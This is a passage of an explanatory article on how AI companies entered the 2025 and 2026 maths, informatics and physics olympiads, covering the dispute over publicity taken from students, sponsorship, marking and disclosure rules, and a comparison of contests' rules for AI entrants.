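Elisa Lorenzo told Fernández de Lis that on the closing night OpenAI was posting on X, had put out a statement and had the media on its side, and that the news was "una bomba", a bombshell. OpenAI waited for the ceremony to end, but the 630 teenagers, most of them unknown outside their own schools, had no comparable way to reach the press. Miguel, the Spanish contestant, thought the companies had tried to take the limelight.

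In *IMO 2025*, the Australian marker makes the most specific claim, that the students lost press coverage to AI. The marker writes that they deserved to be "in the sole limelight for much longer than one hour". The marker welcomes the progress in AI reasoning and expects it to benefit mathematics, but objects to how the companies went about this IMO.

The Italian article *OpenAI, DeepMind e dei giovani adolescenti hanno vinto la medaglia d'oro* (L'Indipendente, 2025) argues that the companies tended to pass over the five students with perfect scores, who had beaten both models. Google's announcement did recognise the students' "significant accomplishments", but only in half a sentence, and the other half introduces the news about Gemini.

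Even the stories that took the students' side told readers little about them. AFP's story in Dawn and the article in Popular Science both lead with the students' victory over the machines and mention the five perfect scores. Neither names any of the five, or says anything about who the students were or how they beat the AI, though Dawn's version does name Dolinar and Wei.

María Gaspar's comment is weaker support than it looks for the claim that the announcements took attention from the students. She says that the AIs can claim what they like and are not competing on equal terms, which is a good objection to comparing the scores but has nothing to do with who got the press coverage. It looks stronger because Fernández de Lis places it directly after Dolinar's defence of the publicity and introduces it as disagreement.

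### Dolinar's reply

Dolinar rejects the charge outright and believes the opposite happened. He told Fernández de Lis that the companies' success put the IMO in major media around the world and that many more people learned it existed. He considers this very positive for the contest's visibility.

He is probably right about the contest. SiliconANGLE, Entrepreneur and Popular Science all explain what the IMO is, presumably because many of their readers had never heard of it. Some of the explanations were careless. Popular Science reported that the students had under four and a half hours for all six problems, which is half the real time. Scientific American gave the number of students as 110, which was the number of countries. Still, readers of either article would learn that the contest exists and that its problems are very hard.

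But the coordinators were worried about the students, who can become harder to notice even as the IMO becomes better known. Someone who first hears of the contest as a test for AI may remember it that way.

The International Mathematical Olympiad (2026) expected a record 685 contestants from 119 countries at that year's contest in Shanghai, compared with 630 from 110 in 2025. This is weak evidence for Dolinar's view. A country can send at most six students, so the total depends mainly on how many countries can organise and pay for a team. A week of good publicity is unlikely to change that within a year, and the move from Australia to China may have made the trip cheaper for many teams.

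The dispute did bring some attention to three students, Miguel, Fernando and Diego. El País described how they trained for six to eight hours a day and quoted their views on university admissions. A national newspaper would probably not have given them so much space eight months after the contest if the AI companies had stayed away.

### Google's million

Dolinar also defends Google, saying it has donated a million dollars to the Olympiad and helped organise the first contest in Africa. Fernández de Lis gives no date for either, so a reader in 2026 could easily assume both were recent.

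Google's funding and the first IMO in Africa were almost certainly connected. In January 2011, Google's director of public policy, Hampton (2011), announced a gift of one million euros, then worth about $1.3 million, to help pay for the five IMOs from 2011 to 2015. These included the first IMO in Africa, held in Cape Town in July 2014, according to the IMO Foundation's *IMO 2014* (2014). John Webb, the secretary of the IMO's advisory board, who later directed the Cape Town event, predicted in the Mail & Guardian's *SA could host global Maths Olympiad* (2011) that Google's support would "help to bring the IMO to South Africa".

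Dolinar may have meant a later donation, but this one fits both parts of his statement. "Helped to organise" probably overstates Google's role, because these accounts describe it only as a donor. Divided equally, the gift comes to €200,000 per contest, about 7% of the €3 million that El País reports as the cost of flights and hotels for a single IMO. Some of the benefit reached students, since several African countries took part for the first time in Cape Town.

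The donation does not address the complaint about 2025. Google made it three years before buying DeepMind and 14 years before the Gemini announcement, and money for flights does not return media attention to the students. The donation comes closer to answering another point in the coordinators' letter, that companies should contribute financially to the IMO if they were going to profit from the marking.

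The companies' money also gives the IMO's leaders a reason to welcome the publicity. Dolinar and Google both told El País that they were "in talks" about the role of AI companies at the 2026 contest and possible funding. OpenAI, whose behaviour coordinators had called rude in 2025, has since become a "Diamond sponsor" of the IMO Association, according to the IMO's notice *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners* (2026). The IMO announced on 4 July 2026 that OpenAI would give a year's subscription to ChatGPT Pro to every gold medallist at that year's contest and to winners of the Maryam Mirzakhani award, named after the first woman to win a Fields Medal.

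Dolinar could still be right. The IMO has to find its three million euros somewhere, and he might not have sought the sponsors if he had thought the publicity harmful. But unlike the unpaid coordinators who disagreed with him, he had a stake in good relations with the companies when he judged their effect on the students. The subscriptions also benefit OpenAI by putting its product in front of students whom AI companies hope to hire.

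### How could anyone measure it?

The Australian marker's claim is about what newspapers would have printed if the companies had kept quiet. To test it against earlier years, someone could count the stories about the IMO in a fixed set of newspapers and websites each July and note which ones name a contestant. The comparison should start no later than 2023, because DeepMind's silver-level result had already attracted the press in 2024.

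The count would have to separate the number of stories about students from their share of the total. If these outlets ran 100 stories about contestants in 2023, and 100 about contestants and 900 about AI in 2025, the students' share would have fallen from 100% to 10% even though the number of stories about them stayed the same. If the outlets instead ran only 60 stories about contestants in 2025, the students would have had 40 fewer stories than in 2023, and Dolinar would still be right that the IMO had become far better known.

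Where the AI stories appeared suggests that many of them did not replace stories about the students. The South China Morning Post filed its story under artificial intelligence, and TechCentral and SiliconANGLE are technology sites. Their editors would probably not have covered a school mathematics contest without an AI angle. AI stories are more likely to have replaced stories about the students at general newspapers, where an editor who has already printed one story about the IMO has little reason to print another.

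National and local papers matter most for the students because they are the ones likely to cover their own country's team. *IMO 2025* reports that Australia's team, competing at home, finished 15th with two gold, two silver and two bronze medals. Comparing how much space Australian papers gave this team and earlier ones would test the marker's claim better than counting headlines about Google.

To learn how the announcements affected the closing night, somebody would have to ask the contestants, because a count of articles wouldn't show it. Dolinar says that AI interests them enormously, but a student could easily be fascinated by the proofs and still wish that OpenAI had waited until morning.

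## How have olympiads treated AI entrants since?

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, had also invited AI companies to its 2025 event, which began in Sucre, Bolivia, just over a week after the IMO ended. According to minutes published by the IOI (2025), Ben Burton, a former IOI president, warned the organising committee about the "immense backlash" at the IMO. He attributed it to a lack of transparency, too little notice and a strong wish to keep the emphasis on the students.

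### The informatics olympiad

By then the IOI was in much the same position as the IMO had been. Its president, Sun Teck Tan, had only just told the committee that AI companies would be competing. The invitations had come out of sponsorship talks he held after March with the treasurer and a member of the technical committee. One company would compete on site and two remotely, with the remote companies starting an hour after the students. Nobody had signed an agreement, and only the on-site company had a protocol to follow.

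In informatics olympiads, a computer runs contestants' programs against test cases, so AI companies don't need to find human markers as they do in mathematics. Volunteers still run the event, and Burton asked the organisers to tell all of them about the AI entrants so that anyone who objected could step aside.

By 28 July the committee had a draft of the rules it should have had in the spring:

- The IOI has to approve any published result, and can't withhold approval unreasonably.
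- Every company waits until 7:30 p.m. on 9 August, a week after the start of the closing ceremony.
- No company mentions another AI company in its announcement.
- The on-site company can say that IOI staff verified its run.
- Remote companies must say that nobody verified or supervised theirs.
- All of them should tell the IOI about any human involvement, in as much detail as possible.

Under the rule for remote companies, a company had to say in its own announcement that nobody had watched its attempt. The IMO had left this issue to a footnote in Google's announcement.

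The delegates who govern the IOI were still unhappy. According to the IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings 27 July 2025* (2025), Tan apologised to them for the poor communication and said there were four remote companies, not two. Mexico and Canada asked how much the companies were paying, but neither got a figure. The treasurer had told the committee that the amounts were "substantial", while another committee member told the delegates that he didn't think they were enough. Delegates complained repeatedly about the lack of transparency, but on the eve of the first paper a solid majority said in a straw poll that they were "mostly okay" with going ahead.

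OpenAI, which was also one of the IOI's new sponsors that year, announced its result on X on 11 August. It said it had entered the online track and scored higher than all but five of the 330 students. So three weeks after its IMO announcement, the company waited a full week when an olympiad had set a date. This suggests that a clear date sent to every company might have been enough to make it wait in July, though it doesn't settle what the IMO had told OpenAI then.

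Near the end of the week, delegates voted 32 to 1 in another straw poll for the idea of an AI competition, with a strong push to make it on-site only. The IOI's scientific committee also wanted it on-site only, with companies bringing their own hardware and the IOI monitoring them and enforcing the limits. The committee warned that this would mean extra work for volunteers and was worth doing only if it brought the IOI a very significant benefit.

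Progress after that was slow. The IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026) describe Tan's plan to run an AI contest at the 2026 IOI "in a more proper and formal way than in 2025". The secretary pointed out that the committee hadn't agreed to hold one, and the committee set up a working group. One member said there had to be a clear plan by June. The committee also discussed charging AI entrants for extra costs. The volunteers already had extra work because of AI, since 9 of the 57 problems proposed for the 2026 contest were low-quality and AI-generated.

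### DeepSeek's gold

AI companies can attempt olympiad papers without an invitation. In November 2025, DeepSeek announced that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had achieved a gold-level score on the 2025 IMO problems. This is the later "gold" that El País mentions.

DeepSeek had much less reason than OpenAI to involve the IMO's organisers. The contest had ended four months earlier, so DeepSeek's announcement took no attention from a closing ceremony. DeepSeek also released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so other researchers could run it themselves, which they couldn't do with the models OpenAI and Google had used in July. But the wait made it harder to rule out that the model had seen the problems and their solutions in training, because they had been online since the summer.

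### The 2026 IMO: who set the rules?

The next IMO took place in Shanghai, with papers on 15 and 16 July 2026 and a closing ceremony on 20 July. The part of the IMO's *Regulations* (2025) specific to Shanghai doesn't mention AI, although the IMO updated it on 23 December 2025, five months after the markers complained. The general part is dated 16 July 2025, the second exam day in Australia, so it came too early to reflect the dispute there.

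The IMO may have sent the companies separate terms. The best description of them comes from an entrant, the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote. Its account appears in an AFP story in Hong Kong's The Standard:

1. Companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam.
2. They had to submit their solutions within a set time, the length of which AFP does not give.
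3. The rules strictly prohibited any human intervention during the test.
4. The IMO's organisers graded the solutions.

If Xiaohongshu's account is accurate, the arrangement was a clear improvement on 2025, because all entrants worked under the same conditions and the grading was planned in advance rather than requested after the exam. But Xiaohongshu does not explain how the IMO checked that people did not help the AI systems. A company that had the problems and worked on its own computers would be in the same position as the IOI's remote entrants, which the IOI had required to describe their runs as unsupervised.

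It is also unclear whether the companies paid, or whether the graders were the same volunteers who had just finished marking the students' scripts. Both were among the markers' main concerns in 2025.

### Two perfect scores

Xiaohongshu and the Chinese telecoms and electronics company Huawei each reported a perfect score of 42. Seven of the 666 students, about 1%, achieved a perfect score.

A promotional text on the website China.com, *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), says that Huawei took part at the IMO's special invitation and quotes congratulations from the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar. He says that Huawei's solutions earned a perfect score "on the problems" of the IMO. As in his statement about Google a year earlier, he vouches for the proofs but not for the conditions under which they were produced.

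The text itself is less precise and says that Huawei's system won the gold medal. In 2025 it was mostly journalists who made that mistake. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) reports that Xiaohongshu's AI team also claimed a gold medal.

Both companies were also keen to be first. The text on China.com describes Huawei's AI agent as the first in the world to get full marks. Richard Chen (2026) credits Xiaohongshu instead in the South China Morning Post story *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. If the organisers graded both sets of solutions after the same exam, the order in which the companies published is weak evidence of their systems' mathematical ability.

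It is unclear whether Google or OpenAI entered, although both had been dealing with the IMO before the contest. AFP described Huawei and Xiaohongshu as the first labs to announce scores and thought others might follow within days, but it named no other entrants. Without a list, nobody outside the IMO can tell how many companies entered besides the two that got full marks, so a company that did badly in Shanghai could keep quiet about it as easily as in 2025.

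### What kind of system scored 42?

Huawei's entry used its assistant Celia (Xiaoyi in Chinese), but not the version on its customers' phones. 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, describes a system built specially for competitions. It has three main parts:

- One part translates a problem from ordinary language into a formal representation.
- A reasoning engine works through long arguments, checks intermediate results and goes back when one fails.
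- A third part lets the system call on outside tools, including programs for symbolic algebra and for drawing geometric figures.

Students have to do their algebra by hand. A program that expands a page of algebra without error would help a contestant a great deal on some problems, so Huawei's 42 is not equivalent to a student's 42. OpenAI had said that its 2025 model used no tools, so in this respect the 2026 result is harder to compare with the students' scores than OpenAI's disputed 2025 result.

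Xiaohongshu's result needs a similar qualification. Chen reports that the model dots-note-3.0 got the perfect score of 42, that it is the lightest of a family of three, and that the company planned to release it openly. But according to DataNorth, the score belongs to a separate branch of the model, not the released version, which DataNorth calls dots3-note Preview. Xiaohongshu placed that branch inside a custom harness that had it write proofs recursively and use tools to evaluate and improve them.

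The difference could be large, as it was when Huang and Yang used a broadly similar procedure with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Xiaohongshu had promised a full technical report on its model within a week of release, but had not published one by 17 August.

### Did anyone wait?

China.com posted the Huawei text at 10:33 p.m. on 21 July, the day after the closing ceremony and the day the teams flew home. Chen's story about Xiaohongshu appeared the following evening.

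The students therefore had about a day to themselves, compared with the few minutes OpenAI left them in 2025 and the week the coordinators had asked for that year. Huawei's announcement on the first day quoted congratulations from the IMO's president. Unless Huawei used them without asking, the IMO seems to have dropped the longer wait or never set one for 2026.

The IMO kept its own publicity focused on the students. In its closing-day statement, the IMO (2026) congratulated the contestants, thanked the coordinators and other volunteers, and didn't mention AI. The year before, its closing-day statement had advertised the AI results as of great interest. On the IMO's *News* (2026) page, the next post after the one on the closing ceremony is a 24 July item about former contestants who had won Fields Medals.

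This is considerate towards the students, but the IMO could still have published one page a week or a month later, listing the entrants, the time limit, the tools allowed and every score. Without that page, the public learns the conditions from the companies' press offices rather than from the outside arbiter proposed in *IMO 2025*.

### Full marks at home

Official entry may soon matter less. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems himself to four AI models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI (Kimi K3). He wrote on LinkedIn that all four scored 42 and that the frontier of AI "has officially moved well past IMO math".

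AFP didn't report who marked the 24 proofs, what the runs cost, how many attempts each model had or whether the models could search the web, where solutions appear within hours of an IMO paper. Das also has an interest in the outcome, since Menlo Ventures is a major investor in Anthropic. A careful marker would need to read all 24 proofs before anyone could fairly compare these scores with the students'.

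Still, the result is believable, because two companies had just earned full marks from the IMO's own graders. If an investor can get the same score from his desk, an IMO invitation gives a company little except the IMO's name. Once several systems score 42, the total no longer distinguishes them. The remaining differences are in time, cost, tools and human help, which neither the 2025 nor the 2026 announcements measured.

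### Physics

Ten days after the IMO closed, Huawei announced a result from the International Physics Olympiad (IPhO). Qianlong's *华为小艺在国际物理奥赛 IPhO 2026高分超出理论金牌线，展现硬核物理推理实力* (2026), another promotional text, says that Celia scored 28.6 out of 30 on the theory paper under the official marking criteria. The IPhO's secretariat was more enthusiastic than Dolinar, calling this "gold-medal performance" a "historic milestone" and saying that generative AI had never before successfully taken part in the theory competition.

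The theory paper accounts for 30 of the IPhO's 50 points. Students also spend hours on an experimental paper, with real equipment, worth the other 20, and their medals depend on the total. A student who scored 28.6 in theory and skipped the experiment would have 28.6 out of 50. "Gold-medal performance" is therefore a looser description here than it was in mathematics, where the AI systems attempted every problem, and this time the olympiad's own officials used it.

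### Should AI have its own contest?

In El País, Terence Tao proposed a separate contest for AI, which could have rules written to suit the entrants. He gave the example of motor racing, which has its own rules about engines and fuel. An AI contest could likewise limit computing power or the number of attempts, limits that would serve no purpose in an exam for teenagers.

Tao advises one such contest, the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO Prize), which the trading firm XTX Markets launched in 2023 with a $10 million fund. The prize has no formal link to the IMO. Its main rounds have required whole-number answers, which a computer can check. In June 2026 it added a contest in which experts mark proofs for six IMO-style problems (AIMO Prize, *Big news! We launched a new competition*, 2026).

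Only models built on three families, OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus, can enter the new contest. Their developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights, so outsiders can check whether a problem was in the training data, which is impossible with a closed model. Anyone can also read and discuss the models' proofs online. But the contest can't measure what the strongest systems can do, because no leading company publishes its training data.

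The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a school contest in which students build and train AI systems, instead wrote rules for a separate AI Models Track alongside its August 2026 contest in Astana, Kazakhstan. These rules are much more detailed than any other olympiad's, and many seem to address the complaints made in 2025.

**Entry.** An organisation can enter up to three models, only one of which can be an unreleased internal model. Entrants don't have to travel. The first model is free, or the first two for sponsors, and each further model costs €25,000.

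In the test, models get three problems on each of two days, with six hours a day to solve them. They submit their work to Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, which scores every entry the same way. Each model can submit up to 50 times per problem. People may start the run, watch it and restart a server that fails, but they can't correct or improve an answer.

Companies must declare whether the model used the internet, outside tools, several agents or prompts written by people. The organisers also expect them to publish the time, cost and number of tokens used. The model itself has to write a short report on each problem within 30 minutes of the end of the day.

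The IOAI gives every AI entry a percentile rank among the AI models, but only models that the public can use and whose results the jury can reproduce are eligible for gold, silver or bronze. The certificates are issued separately from the students' ceremony, and only the IOAI may compare the AI entries with the students.

Under these rules, neither OpenAI nor Google could have won an award with the unreleased models they used in July 2025. They would have received only a rank for reference.

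The rules also have weak points. The jury consists of the students' international jury and, if the board approves, one representative from each company that enters. These representatives can raise questions and propose decisions, though the scientific committee and the board have the final say. Because the track is entirely remote, the ban on human help depends largely on the companies' honesty. The IOI's delegates had wanted to allow only on-site entry. That rule would be safer, but it could exclude the systems people most want to see tested, because companies can't easily ship the hardware for their largest models to a school contest.

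### How the schemes compare

| Contest | Rules known in advance? | Who marks? | Would a bad result come out? | Do companies pay? | Wait before publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | No | Coordinators, a computer or the company's own markers | Only if the company chose | No known fee | Nine days requested of cooperating companies, but OpenAI published the same day |
| IOI 2025 | Drafted at the event | A computer | No rule required it | Yes, an undisclosed sum | One week |
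| IMO 2026 | None in the regulations | The organisers, according to Xiaohongshu | No sign of it | Unknown | About one day in practice |
| IOAI 2026 | Yes | A computer, with checks by a jury | Yes, as a percentile rank | From the second model, or the third for sponsors | Official results after about six weeks |
| AIMO Prize, June 2026 | Yes | Experts | The proofs are open to discussion | Not stated in the launch post | No student results to overshadow |

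The IMO has made the most progress on marking, since its organisers seem to have graded everyone's work as standard practice in 2026. Disclosure has improved least, and both the IOI and the IOAI ask companies to disclose far more than the IMO does.

The IOI took the companies' money, as the markers had wanted the IMO to do, but its delegates were angry because nobody would tell them how much it was. The IOAI avoids that argument by publishing its price, which also makes it clearer that a company has paid for a place and not for a result.

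Even the IOAI's rules don't explicitly ban a company from announcing its own result before the official ranking, though they forbid companies to release the problems early and set a schedule for the ranking. The IOI's draft from Sucre did include such a ban. Committee members wrote that draft in a few days, with the IMO's troubles fresh in their minds.
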